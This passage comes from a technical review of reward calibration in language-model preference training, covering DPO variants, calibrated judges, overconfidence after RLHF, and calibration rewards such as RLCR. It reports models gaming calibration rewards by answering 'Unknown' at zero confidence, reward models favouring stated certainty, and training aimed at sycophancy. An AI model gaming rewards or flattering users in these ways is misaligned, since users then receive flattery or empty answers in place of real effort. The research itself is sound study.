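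Like DPO, the method starts from the formula for the optimal policy, solved for the reward. But instead of putting it into the Bradley–Terry loss, where the reward disappears, Mao and colleagues write it once for each of two responses and subtract. The term that nobody can compute cancels, as it does in DPO, but the rewards remain:

β log [π*(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − β log [π*(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)] = [r(x, A) − r(x, B)] / s(x)

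Here s(x) is the standard deviation of the scores of all sampled responses to the prompt. The loss is the squared difference between the left side, computed with the current policy, and the right side. For the three summaries, the target gap between the first and second is 14 times the gap between the second and third.

As in GRPO, dividing by s(x) has the drawback that a perfectly calibrated reward model would train the same policy as one whose scores were all twice as large.

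Mao and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data and on Reddit summaries. They sampled 8 responses per dialogue prompt and 16 per Reddit post and scored them with a reward model, which also ranked the pairs used for DPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, value-based calibration's win rate against DPO exceeded its loss rate by 6.5 percentage points on dialogue and 20.9 points on summaries. Two PhD students also compared the methods blind on samples of 100 prompts. They preferred value-based calibration to DPO by 37.5% to 30.5% on dialogue and by 45.5% to 28.5% on summaries. The result on summaries is more convincing than the one on dialogue, which could easily be chance.

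The researchers suggest that the method did better on summaries because the reward model was more accurate there, at 73.3% compared with 67.8% on dialogue. This explanation is plausible, since errors in the reward gaps do more harm to a method that uses their sizes, but two datasets are too few to establish it.

The experiment also can't show how much the gaps themselves helped, because value-based calibration differs from DPO in two other ways. It uses a squared loss with a finite target, and it gives more weight to the pairs that the policy fits worst. Mao and colleagues didn't include IPO, which would have been the natural comparison because it also uses a squared loss but has the same target for every pair.

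Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, address a different problem, which is that DPO can make both responses less likely. Write h(y) for log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. The Cal-DPO loss on a pair is

−log σ(h(A) − h(B)) + (h(A) − 1/(2β))² + (h(B) + 1/(2β))²

The squared terms pull h toward 1/(2β) for the chosen response and −1/(2β) for the rejected one. With β = 0.1, these targets are 5 and −5, so the chosen response should become about 148 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the rejected one about 1/148 as likely.

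Xiao and colleagues describe this as matching the scale of the true reward. Their general formula uses true rewards, but ordinary preference data doesn't contain any, so they set the reward to ½ for every chosen response and −½ for every rejected one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 1 means 73% of people prefer the chosen response. Every pair therefore has the same target, whether the choice was obvious or nearly even. Cal-DPO fixes the levels of the implicit rewards but adds no information about how strong preferences are.

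Cal-DPO seems to prevent the chosen response from becoming less likely. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, the chosen responses' implicit reward fell below zero with DPO but kept rising with Cal-DPO. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, was 28.1% before preference training, 21.8% after DPO and 34.9% after Cal-DPO. On IFEval, DPO scored 10.5 and Cal-DPO 21.7.

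The improvement was smaller on open-ended text. The table shows win rates, as judged by GPT-4, for versions of Pythia-2.8B against the model after supervised fine-tuning and against the responses labelers chose in the dataset. CPO, another variant of DPO, adds ordinary training on the chosen response.

| Method | Summaries, against fine-tuned model | Summaries, against chosen responses | Dialogue, against fine-tuned model | Dialogue, against chosen responses |
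|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2% | 57.6% | 69.3% | 59.4% |
| CPO | 73.1% | 58.9% | 72.3% | 63.4% |
| Cal-DPO | 75.6% | 59.4% | 73.5% | 64.6% |

Cal-DPO beat DPO by about 2 to 5 points, but its lead over CPO was only 0.5 to 2.5 points, which could reflect variation between training runs. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping the chosen response's probability high, which CPO also does, rather than from the scale of the targets.

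### Margins, label smoothing and ensembles

Other common changes to the training of reward models also affect the scale of their scores, sometimes unintentionally. A margin requires the chosen response to score higher than the rejected one by at least some amount. One way to add a margin m to the standard loss is

−log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B) − m)

This pushes scores further apart than labelers' choices justify. If 73% of labelers prefer A and m is 1, the loss is lowest when the score difference is about 1.6, which the logistic function converts to 84%. A developer might still want a margin, such as a larger one for pairs that labelers rated as very different, but the scores then no longer predict how people will choose.

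SLiC, one of the methods that Mao and colleagues compare with theirs, uses a margin δ in a loss without a logistic function:

max(0, δ − score of A + score of B)

The loss on a pair is zero once the difference reaches δ. When labelers disagree, the average loss is lowest at a difference of exactly δ whether the majority is 51% or 99%, so the difference does not indicate how strong the preference is.

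Label smoothing has the opposite effect. It assumes each label has some chance, such as 10%, of being wrong. When all labelers agree, the score difference that minimizes the loss is then 2.2 rather than infinite, which helps if a reward model is memorizing its data. But if the labels already reflect real disagreement, smoothing understates preferences, turning a 73% majority into a prediction of 68%. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, smoothing also lowered the trained policy's win rate.

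An ensemble combines several separately trained reward models. If three models give leads of 1.0, 1.2 and −0.4 to the better summary of the beach post, the average is 0.6, which corresponds to a 65% preference. Averaging makes the predicted preference less confident where the models disagree, and some developers go further by using the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement. These methods can reduce overconfidence on unfamiliar responses, but they can't correct an error that all the models share, such as a preference for long answers learned from the same labelers. Agnihotri and Kapoor call ensembles an imperfect way to prevent overoptimization.

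### Training with a calibrated judge

*Calibrated Decision Rewards*, by Agnihotri and Kapoor, tests more directly whether a calibrated reward trains a better model. Its task is mathematics, where each answer is right or wrong, so the reward is meant to be the probability that an answer is correct rather than the share of readers who would prefer it. The researchers could therefore check the reward against the truth throughout training.

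Their judge is a 26-billion-parameter model built from Qwen3.8-27B, with a new final layer that outputs a probability for each possible answer to a question. The question here is whether the response's final answer is correct. The judge reads the two options in both orders, and the researchers average the results to reduce the effect of order. They then apply Platt scaling, which adjusts a probability p with two fitted numbers:

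reward = σ(a × log [p / (1 − p)] + b)

They fitted a and b to 1,024 labeled answers from four other language models and kept them fixed during training. The fit gave a = 1.04 and b = −0.56, so a raw probability of 80% becomes a reward of 0.71.

Platt scaling with a positive slope a never changes the ranking of answers, but it changes the gaps between their probabilities. Raw probabilities of 0.90 and 0.50 become 0.85 and 0.36, so the gap grows from 0.40 to 0.48. Raw probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05 become 0.12 and 0.03, so the gap shrinks from 0.15 to 0.09. Since Agnihotri and Kapoor used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, these changes affect how strongly the policy learns from each answer.

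The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, which is much smaller than the judge. It trained for 100 steps on 5,584 problems, with eight answers to each problem in a batch. The runs differed only in the reward. The answer-key reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The random reward was a coin flip, included because some Qwen models improve at mathematics even when the reward is meaningless. The softmax judge used the original Qwen3.8-27B and took its probabilities from the next-token probabilities of the option letters. The table shows the results on MATH500, with four answers to each problem.

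| Reward | Accuracy | Average answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | 837 |
| Random | 72.8% | 863 |
| Softmax judge | 75.5% | 856 |
| Calibrated decision judge | 76.8% | 1,056 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 1,049 |

Training the policy with the decision judge worked about as well as training it with the answer key, although the judge had no access to correct answers. Training with the judge beat training with the random reward by 4.0 points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 6.1), so the improvement wasn't just an effect of running reinforcement learning on a Qwen model.

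The decision judge's probabilities were also much better than the softmax judge's. Over 25,600 answers that the policy wrote during training, the decision judge had an expected calibration error of 0.074 and a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.141 and 0.106 for the softmax judge. The decision judge's average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy, so there was no sign that the policy was learning to exploit the judge.

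But halving the calibration error did not clearly produce a better policy. The two policies differed by 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 3.1. Halfway through training, the policy trained with the softmax judge was ahead, 74.8% to 73.9%. Agnihotri and Kapoor had predicted that their judge would train the better policy, and they describe the comparison as unresolved. They trained with each reward on only one random seed, and testing the same saved model twice gave results about a point apart.

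The experiment was unlikely to show a large difference. The softmax judge already gave about 70% of the improvement that the answer key gave, which left only 1.4 points for a better judge to gain. In 57% of the groups, the eight answers were all correct or all wrong, so a better judge could help only in the other 43%.

Some of the calibration difference also couldn't have affected training. Both judges underestimated the policy's accuracy on average, the decision judge by 4 to 6 percentage points and the softmax judge by 9 to 13. An error that lowers every reward for a problem by the same amount cancels out in GRPO, but it still counts toward expected calibration error.

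Even a clear win for the decision judge wouldn't have shown that calibration was the cause. The experiment applied Platt scaling to both judges, using the same 1,024 labels, so it didn't compare calibrated rewards with uncalibrated ones. The decision judge also ranked answers better. When only one of eight answers was correct, it gave that answer the highest reward 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the softmax judge. Training one policy on the decision judge's raw probabilities and another on its scaled ones would have isolated the effect of calibration, because the ranking would have been identical.

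It is also unclear how far the results apply to open-ended prose. Agnihotri and Kapoor did not train a policy with an ordinary scalar reward model. On two benchmarks of preferred and rejected responses, such a model predicted the better response more accurately than their decision judge did. After both were calibrated with 100 labels, the scalar model's Brier score was 0.079 on RM-Bench and 0.153 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.160 and 0.214 for the judge. The researchers also have a stake in the outcome because they work at FuturixAI, which built the judge.

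The judge's calibration was worse on hard problems. In a second experiment, the policy trained for 50 steps on the 1,758 problems where it had originally succeeded in at most three of eight attempts. The reward combined the judge's probability with partial credit for the steps before the first error. The judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were correct. The policy reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for a policy trained on the same problems with the answer key, a difference that could be due to chance.

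Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the shortfall to overconfidence, but the judge was also worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones on these problems. It scored 0.89 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.96 in the main experiment. Correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, partly because wrong answers got credit for their correct steps. This narrower gap gave the policy a weaker signal to learn from than the answer key's rewards of 1 and 0.

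The overconfidence probably arose because the Platt scaling was fitted to a set of answers of which about 36% were correct. The judge's probabilities were too low on the full set of problems, where the policy was usually right, and too high on the hard ones, where it was usually wrong, so no single fixed correction could suit both. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose refitting the scaling's two parameters with about 100 labeled answers to hard problems, which would leave the judge's ranking of answers unchanged.

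## How the reward shapes the confidence a trained model expresses

A reward model can be well calibrated while the language model trained with it is badly overconfident. The reward model estimates which response people will prefer, while the language model's confidence is about whether its own answers are right. Researchers measure that confidence either from the probabilities the model gives to possible answers or by asking it to state a number, which is called verbalized confidence. The two measures can differ, as when a model gives "Paris" a probability of 99.9% and then writes that it is 80% sure.

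### Answer probabilities before and after training

The best-known early evidence is a pair of charts in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They compare the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options A to D on multiple-choice questions with how often those options were right. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, but post-training, which included RLHF, made its calibration significantly worse. Lost knowledge can't easily explain this, because the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI gave them.

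A year earlier, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had seen the same problem in an assistant trained like Bai and colleagues' and found that a simple correction, temperature scaling, largely fixed it. Their temperature of 2.5 divides the log odds between two answers by 2.5, so a 95–5 split becomes 76–24. The same temperature worked on three tests, though they warned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways temperature scaling couldn't fix.

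The formula for the optimal policy suggests why a single temperature could be enough to correct the trained model's confidence. Suppose a calibrated pretrained model gives two possible answers probabilities of 70% and 30%, and labelers always choose the correct one. A calibrated reward model with the same information also predicts a 70% chance that labelers will choose the first answer, so it scores that answer 0.85 higher. With β = 1, the optimal policy adds this 0.85 to the reference model's log odds, also 0.85, and the first answer's probability rises to 84% because the same evidence is counted twice. With β = 0.1, the probability is above 99.9%. In general, the log odds grow by a factor of 1 + 1/β, and a temperature of 1 + 1/β reverses this exactly. In practice the correction can only be approximate, because real reward models have different information from the policy.

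In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the measurement to free-text answers. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 responses say Paris, the confidence is 70%. In over 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, pretrained models that answered directly, even the smallest, were nearly always well calibrated. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident.

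Their explanation starts from the loss function. Suppose a model is 70% confident on two-choice questions that it gets right 60% of the time. Its average log loss is 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both minimize log loss, so they tend to remove such gaps between confidence and accuracy, provided the model can predict its answer before it starts writing.

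A reward for correct answers has the opposite effect. If one of two answers is right 60% of the time, a policy that gives it 60% of the time is correct in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases, while a policy that always gives it is correct in 60%. The best policy therefore always gives that answer, which by this measure looks like complete certainty.

Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The version trained with DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the pretrained version and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated. This points to preference training as the cause, although the comparison covers only one family of models. The DPO loss is a proper scoring rule for predicting which response labelers will choose, but that doesn't make it a proper scoring rule for predicting which answer is correct.

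Step-by-step reasoning can also disturb calibration without preference training. When pretrained models reasoned through grade-school mathematics problems, they were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but its share of the samples was much lower than its accuracy.

### Stated confidence in recent models

The confidence a model states when asked can be better calibrated than its token probabilities. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found this for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2 on three datasets in *Just Ask for Calibration*. Combined with temperature scaling, asking often cut expected calibration error by more than half. Asking also works for commercial models whose developers don't reveal token probabilities.

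Models released in 2025 and 2026 differ a great deal. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of them on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Opus was slightly underconfident on all four types of question. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367.

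Newer and more capable models can still be very overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence in nearly all its answers, but about 82% of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier of two conditions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. They removed unsuitable ones, leaving 87. The model's estimated chance of success on these averaged 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Its estimates were still useful for choosing what to work on, because a solved problem had a higher estimate than an unsolved one about 71% of the time.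 Forecasting success on a research problem is harder than judging a finished answer, so this result is weak evidence about the model's confidence in everyday use.

None of these three studies tested the same models before preference training, so they can't show how much of the overconfidence comes from the reward.

### Reward models that favor high confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the reward model causes overconfidence. They first prompted models to answer common-sense questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Models with only supervised fine-tuning gave a range of ratings, while versions further trained with PPO or DPO gave mostly high ones.

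They then took about 3,000 pairs of chosen and rejected responses from RewardBench and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of each response. High ratings were random numbers from 7 to 10, and low ratings were from 0 to 3. The prompt explained the scale. The table shows how ArmoRM scored the responses.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Chosen against rejected, no ratings | Chosen scored higher in 92% of pairs |
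| Same chosen response, high against low rating | High rating scored higher in 97% |
| Same rejected response, high against low rating | High rating scored higher in 87% |
| Chosen with low rating against rejected with high rating | Rejected scored higher in 59% |

ArmoRM favored high confidence in good responses, which is reasonable, but also in bad ones, and a single added line was enough to reverse many of its correct rankings. A DPO-trained model used as a reward model had the same bias to a lesser degree, preferring the high rating on about 60% of both chosen and rejected responses.

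This is a ranking error, so changing β can't correct it. A policy trained on such a reward scores best by stating high confidence every time. The bias may arise because ordinary preference data rarely contains confidence ratings, so the reward model scores those ratings using whatever it has learned from other confident language.

### Two ways to correct the reward

The first fix, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. Leng and colleagues made four versions of each preference pair by adding a high and a low rating to both responses. They then fine-tuned an existing reward model with the loss

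−log σ(r(A, high) − r(A, low)) − log σ(r(B, low) − r(B, high))

where A is the chosen response and B the rejected one. This rewards high confidence in A and low confidence in B, and it requires no new labels. In one Llama-based reward model, the share of rejected responses that scored higher with a high rating fell from 94% to 38%. Accuracy on responses without ratings barely changed, at 83% before and 82% after.

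PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during PPO. It removes the confidence rating from the response, scores what remains, and compares this score r with a running average m of recent scores. If s is the stated confidence, rescaled to between 0 and 1, the reward is

r + 2 × (r − m) × (s − 0.5)

Suppose the running average is 1.0. An answer that scores 1.4 gets a reward of 1.72 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.16 if it states 20%. An answer that scores 0.4 gets −0.08 at 90% confidence and 0.76 at 20%.

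PPO-C has two weaknesses. Its reward is linear in the stated confidence, so the best rating is always 0 or 10, even when the model is right 60% of the time. It also compares scores from different prompts, although Bradley–Terry scores have an arbitrary offset for each prompt, so a model could learn to state low confidence on prompts where the reward model happens to give every answer a low score.

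Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on 20,480 prompts. For both fixes, a quarter of the single-turn prompts included a request for a confidence rating. As a control, they ran PPO with these prompts and the original reward model. The table shows ECE and accuracy for Llama3-8B on three of their six datasets when the model reasons step by step. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions.

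| Training | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.437 (54.8%) | 0.193 (71.0%) | 0.444 (41.7%) |
| PPO | 0.257 (73.9%) | 0.177 (73.6%) | 0.473 (41.1%) |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 0.255 (74.3%) | 0.265 (71.9%) | 0.554 (40.8%) |
| PPO-M | 0.191 (77.0%) | 0.156 (73.5%) | 0.428 (43.7%) |
| PPO-C | 0.155 (76.4%) | 0.117 (71.9%) | 0.329 (46.8%) |

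The paper says that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but its ECE figures are mixed. Across both models, all six datasets and two styles of answering, PPO raised ECE in 11 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 13. Better accuracy explains some of the improvement, because it lowers the ECE of a model that is always nearly certain.

The control, which added confidence prompts to PPO, is better evidence that the reward model causes overconfidence, because its training rewarded stated confidence directly. Adding the prompts raised expected calibration error (ECE) in 9 of 12 comparisons for Llama, but in only 6 of 12 for Mistral.

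Both fixes lowered ECE relative to ordinary PPO, PPO-M in 23 of 24 comparisons and PPO-C in all 24, with accuracy about the same. But much of the improvement came from lower confidence overall rather than from better separation of right and wrong answers. On GSM8K, adding each model's ECE to its accuracy suggests that average stated confidence was close to 100% after PPO, 96% after PPO-M and 92% after PPO-C. The chance that a right answer had a higher confidence rating than a wrong one, counting ties as half, rose only from 52% to 55% or 56% (guessing would give 50%).

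Neither fix, PPO-M or PPO-C, clearly affected chat quality. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations, Llama scored 8.00 after PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. On ArenaHard, it scored 14.6, 14.1 and 13.7 respectively. Mistral scored slightly higher with either fix than with PPO on MT-Bench, but on ArenaHard it scored higher with one and lower with the other.

A version of PPO-M for DPO did better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On GSM8K, it cut a Mistral model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.418 to 0.189 and raised the chance that the model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one from 53% to 72%. Ordinary DPO on the same extra data reached 0.346 and 60%, so the confidence ratings helped beyond the effect of the extra data.

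### Training toward sycophancy

The GPT-4o episode showed that a reward for approval can make a model flatter its users, and such a reward might also damage calibration. Sahoo (2026) tested this in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* by training Qwen3-8B with GRPO to agree with wrong answers planted in the prompt. The reward was +1 for agreeing, −1 for contradicting and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for words that express certainty. Sahoo trained another copy of the model with supervised fine-tuning on correct answers to trivia questions.

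On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 after training on trivia and 0.103 after training for sycophancy. Neither difference from the sycophantic model was statistically significant (p = 0.38 and p = 0.41). The study found no large loss of calibration, but it could have missed a modest effect, since the 95% confidence interval for the sycophantic model's ECE ran from 0.082 to 0.135.

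The training may have been too weak to change much. It lasted 750 steps, and Qwen had already corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts before it began. The test also measured the probabilities the model assigned to options A to D, while the reward favored confident wording. Sycophancy training could have made the model sound much more certain without changing those probabilities.

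Sahoo also recalibrated each model on 200 held-out questions and argues that the sycophantic model kept some extra error, with an ECE of 0.042 compared with 0.037 for the trivia-trained model. But the original model's ECE after the same recalibration was 0.060, so this isn't good evidence of lasting damage.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

Where a program can check answers, the reward can include the accuracy of the stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

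c − (q − c)²

A correct answer at 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81. For a question that the model gets right 60% of the time, the average reward is

0.6 × [1 − (1 − q)²] + 0.4 × [0 − q²] = 0.36 − (q − 0.6)²

The average is highest when q is 0.6. The table compares this reward with each of its parts.

| Answer and stated confidence | Correctness only | Squared error only | RLCR |
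|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer, 100% | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Best answer, 60% | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| Best answer, 0% | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Answer certain to be wrong, 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the reward depends only on correctness, the model's stated confidence doesn't affect it. RLCR also subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence, so the average reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be correct and states the actual probability that it is correct. An answer that is correct with probability p, stated with confidence p, gets an average reward of p², so answers more likely to be correct get a higher reward. Damani and colleagues prove that, in this sense, adding the squared error doesn't conflict with accuracy.

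In an experiment on reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), Qwen2.5-7B was trained on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of those paragraphs removed. Training for correctness alone gave an accuracy of 63.0% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37. That error equals the gap between 63% and 100%, so the model was stating about 100% confidence in every answer. RLCR gave an accuracy of 62.1% and an ECE of 0.03. On mathematics, the two methods were about equally accurate, and RLCR lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10.

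The improvement carried over only partly to other kinds of questions. On six datasets unlike the training data, the average ECE was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training for correctness and 0.21 after RLCR. An error of 21 percentage points is still large, and the model sometimes expressed high confidence in several contradictory answers to the same question.

Asking the model to reason about its uncertainty helped much less than changing the reward. On the original task, it lowered the correctness-trained model's ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model reached 0.09 without writing out such reasoning. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps the same reward for the answer and also uses the confidence the model states during its reasoning.

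### Calibrated wrong answers

The last row of the table shows why the squared error can't be the whole reward. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a stated confidence of zero, has no calibration error and gets a reward of 0, while an honest attempt at the 60% question gets −0.24 on average. A policy that maximizes this reward should stop trying to answer difficult questions.

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this in practice when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different rewards on questions similar to Damani and colleagues'. The table shows the model's accuracy by difficulty.

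| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Models trained on rewards that allow this trick sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Including correctness in the reward doesn't prevent this if the penalty is too heavy. With twice the squared error, the best average reward for a question is p × (2p − 1). This is negative when p is below 50%, so giving up, which scores 0, is better on those questions. With log loss, the same is true below about 65%, which includes the 60% question. This fits the results, where the heavier penalties reduced accuracy proportionally most on hard questions.

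Both heavier penalties left accuracy on easy questions almost unchanged on one set of mathematics problems, but on another set they reduced accuracy to about zero, even on easy problems where training with the correctness reward gave 53%.

These experiments count "Unknown" as a wrong answer, but many users would prefer it to a guess. A developer who wants a model to decline whenever it is less than 50% sure could choose the doubled penalty. However, the collapse on easy problems shows that training may lead the model to decline even when it is more than 50% sure.

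### Text with no single right answer

RLCR needs a way to mark each answer right or wrong, and Tan and colleagues name partial credit as future work. Some statements in a summary or a condolence letter can be marked this way, even though the whole text can't. Tan and colleagues cite a method that attaches a confidence to every sentence and uses a log loss to reward that confidence, based on whether a judge finds the sentence factually correct. A model summarizing the beach post might then assign 99% confidence to the claim that the poster is going on a date and 30% to the claim that he recently ended a long relationship.

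A model could raise its average reward per sentence by adding obvious truths, as with Arena's factuality score. If the reward is instead the sum of the RLCR rewards for each claim, longer answers earn more because each calibrated claim adds p², which is never negative.

The judge's mistakes also affect the confidence the model expresses. If a judge accepts 80% of claims when only 60% are true, the reward trains the model to state 80% confidence. The model would then be calibrated to the judge's approval but overconfident about the facts.

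In matters of taste, the only fact a model's confidence can match is the share of readers who would like the result. Li and colleagues used a squared-error reward to train judges to predict that share, and a writing model could in principle be trained to do the same for its own drafts. These predictions might help a developer choose between drafts, but they are of little use to someone reading a story.

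In ordinary prose, people mostly express doubt with words such as "I think" or "probably", and reward models may also discourage these. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that OpenAssistant's reward model gave average scores of 4.0 to plain statements, 0.8 to statements with expressions of certainty and −1.9 to statements with expressions of doubt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the plain and doubtful versions would predict that people prefer the plain one more than 99% of the time. This reward would therefore teach a model to leave out expressions of doubt more than to add expressions of certainty.

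In the same research, people relied on plain statements 86% of the time and on statements that expressed doubt 10% of the time. Raising the temperature corrected the answer probabilities but did not stop the language models from preferring expressions of certainty to expressions of doubt. Leng and colleagues tested their fixes with numerical ratings on questions that have known answers, and their chat benchmarks measured overall quality, so it isn't clear whether correcting the reward in this way would also help models hedge more appropriately in long answers.
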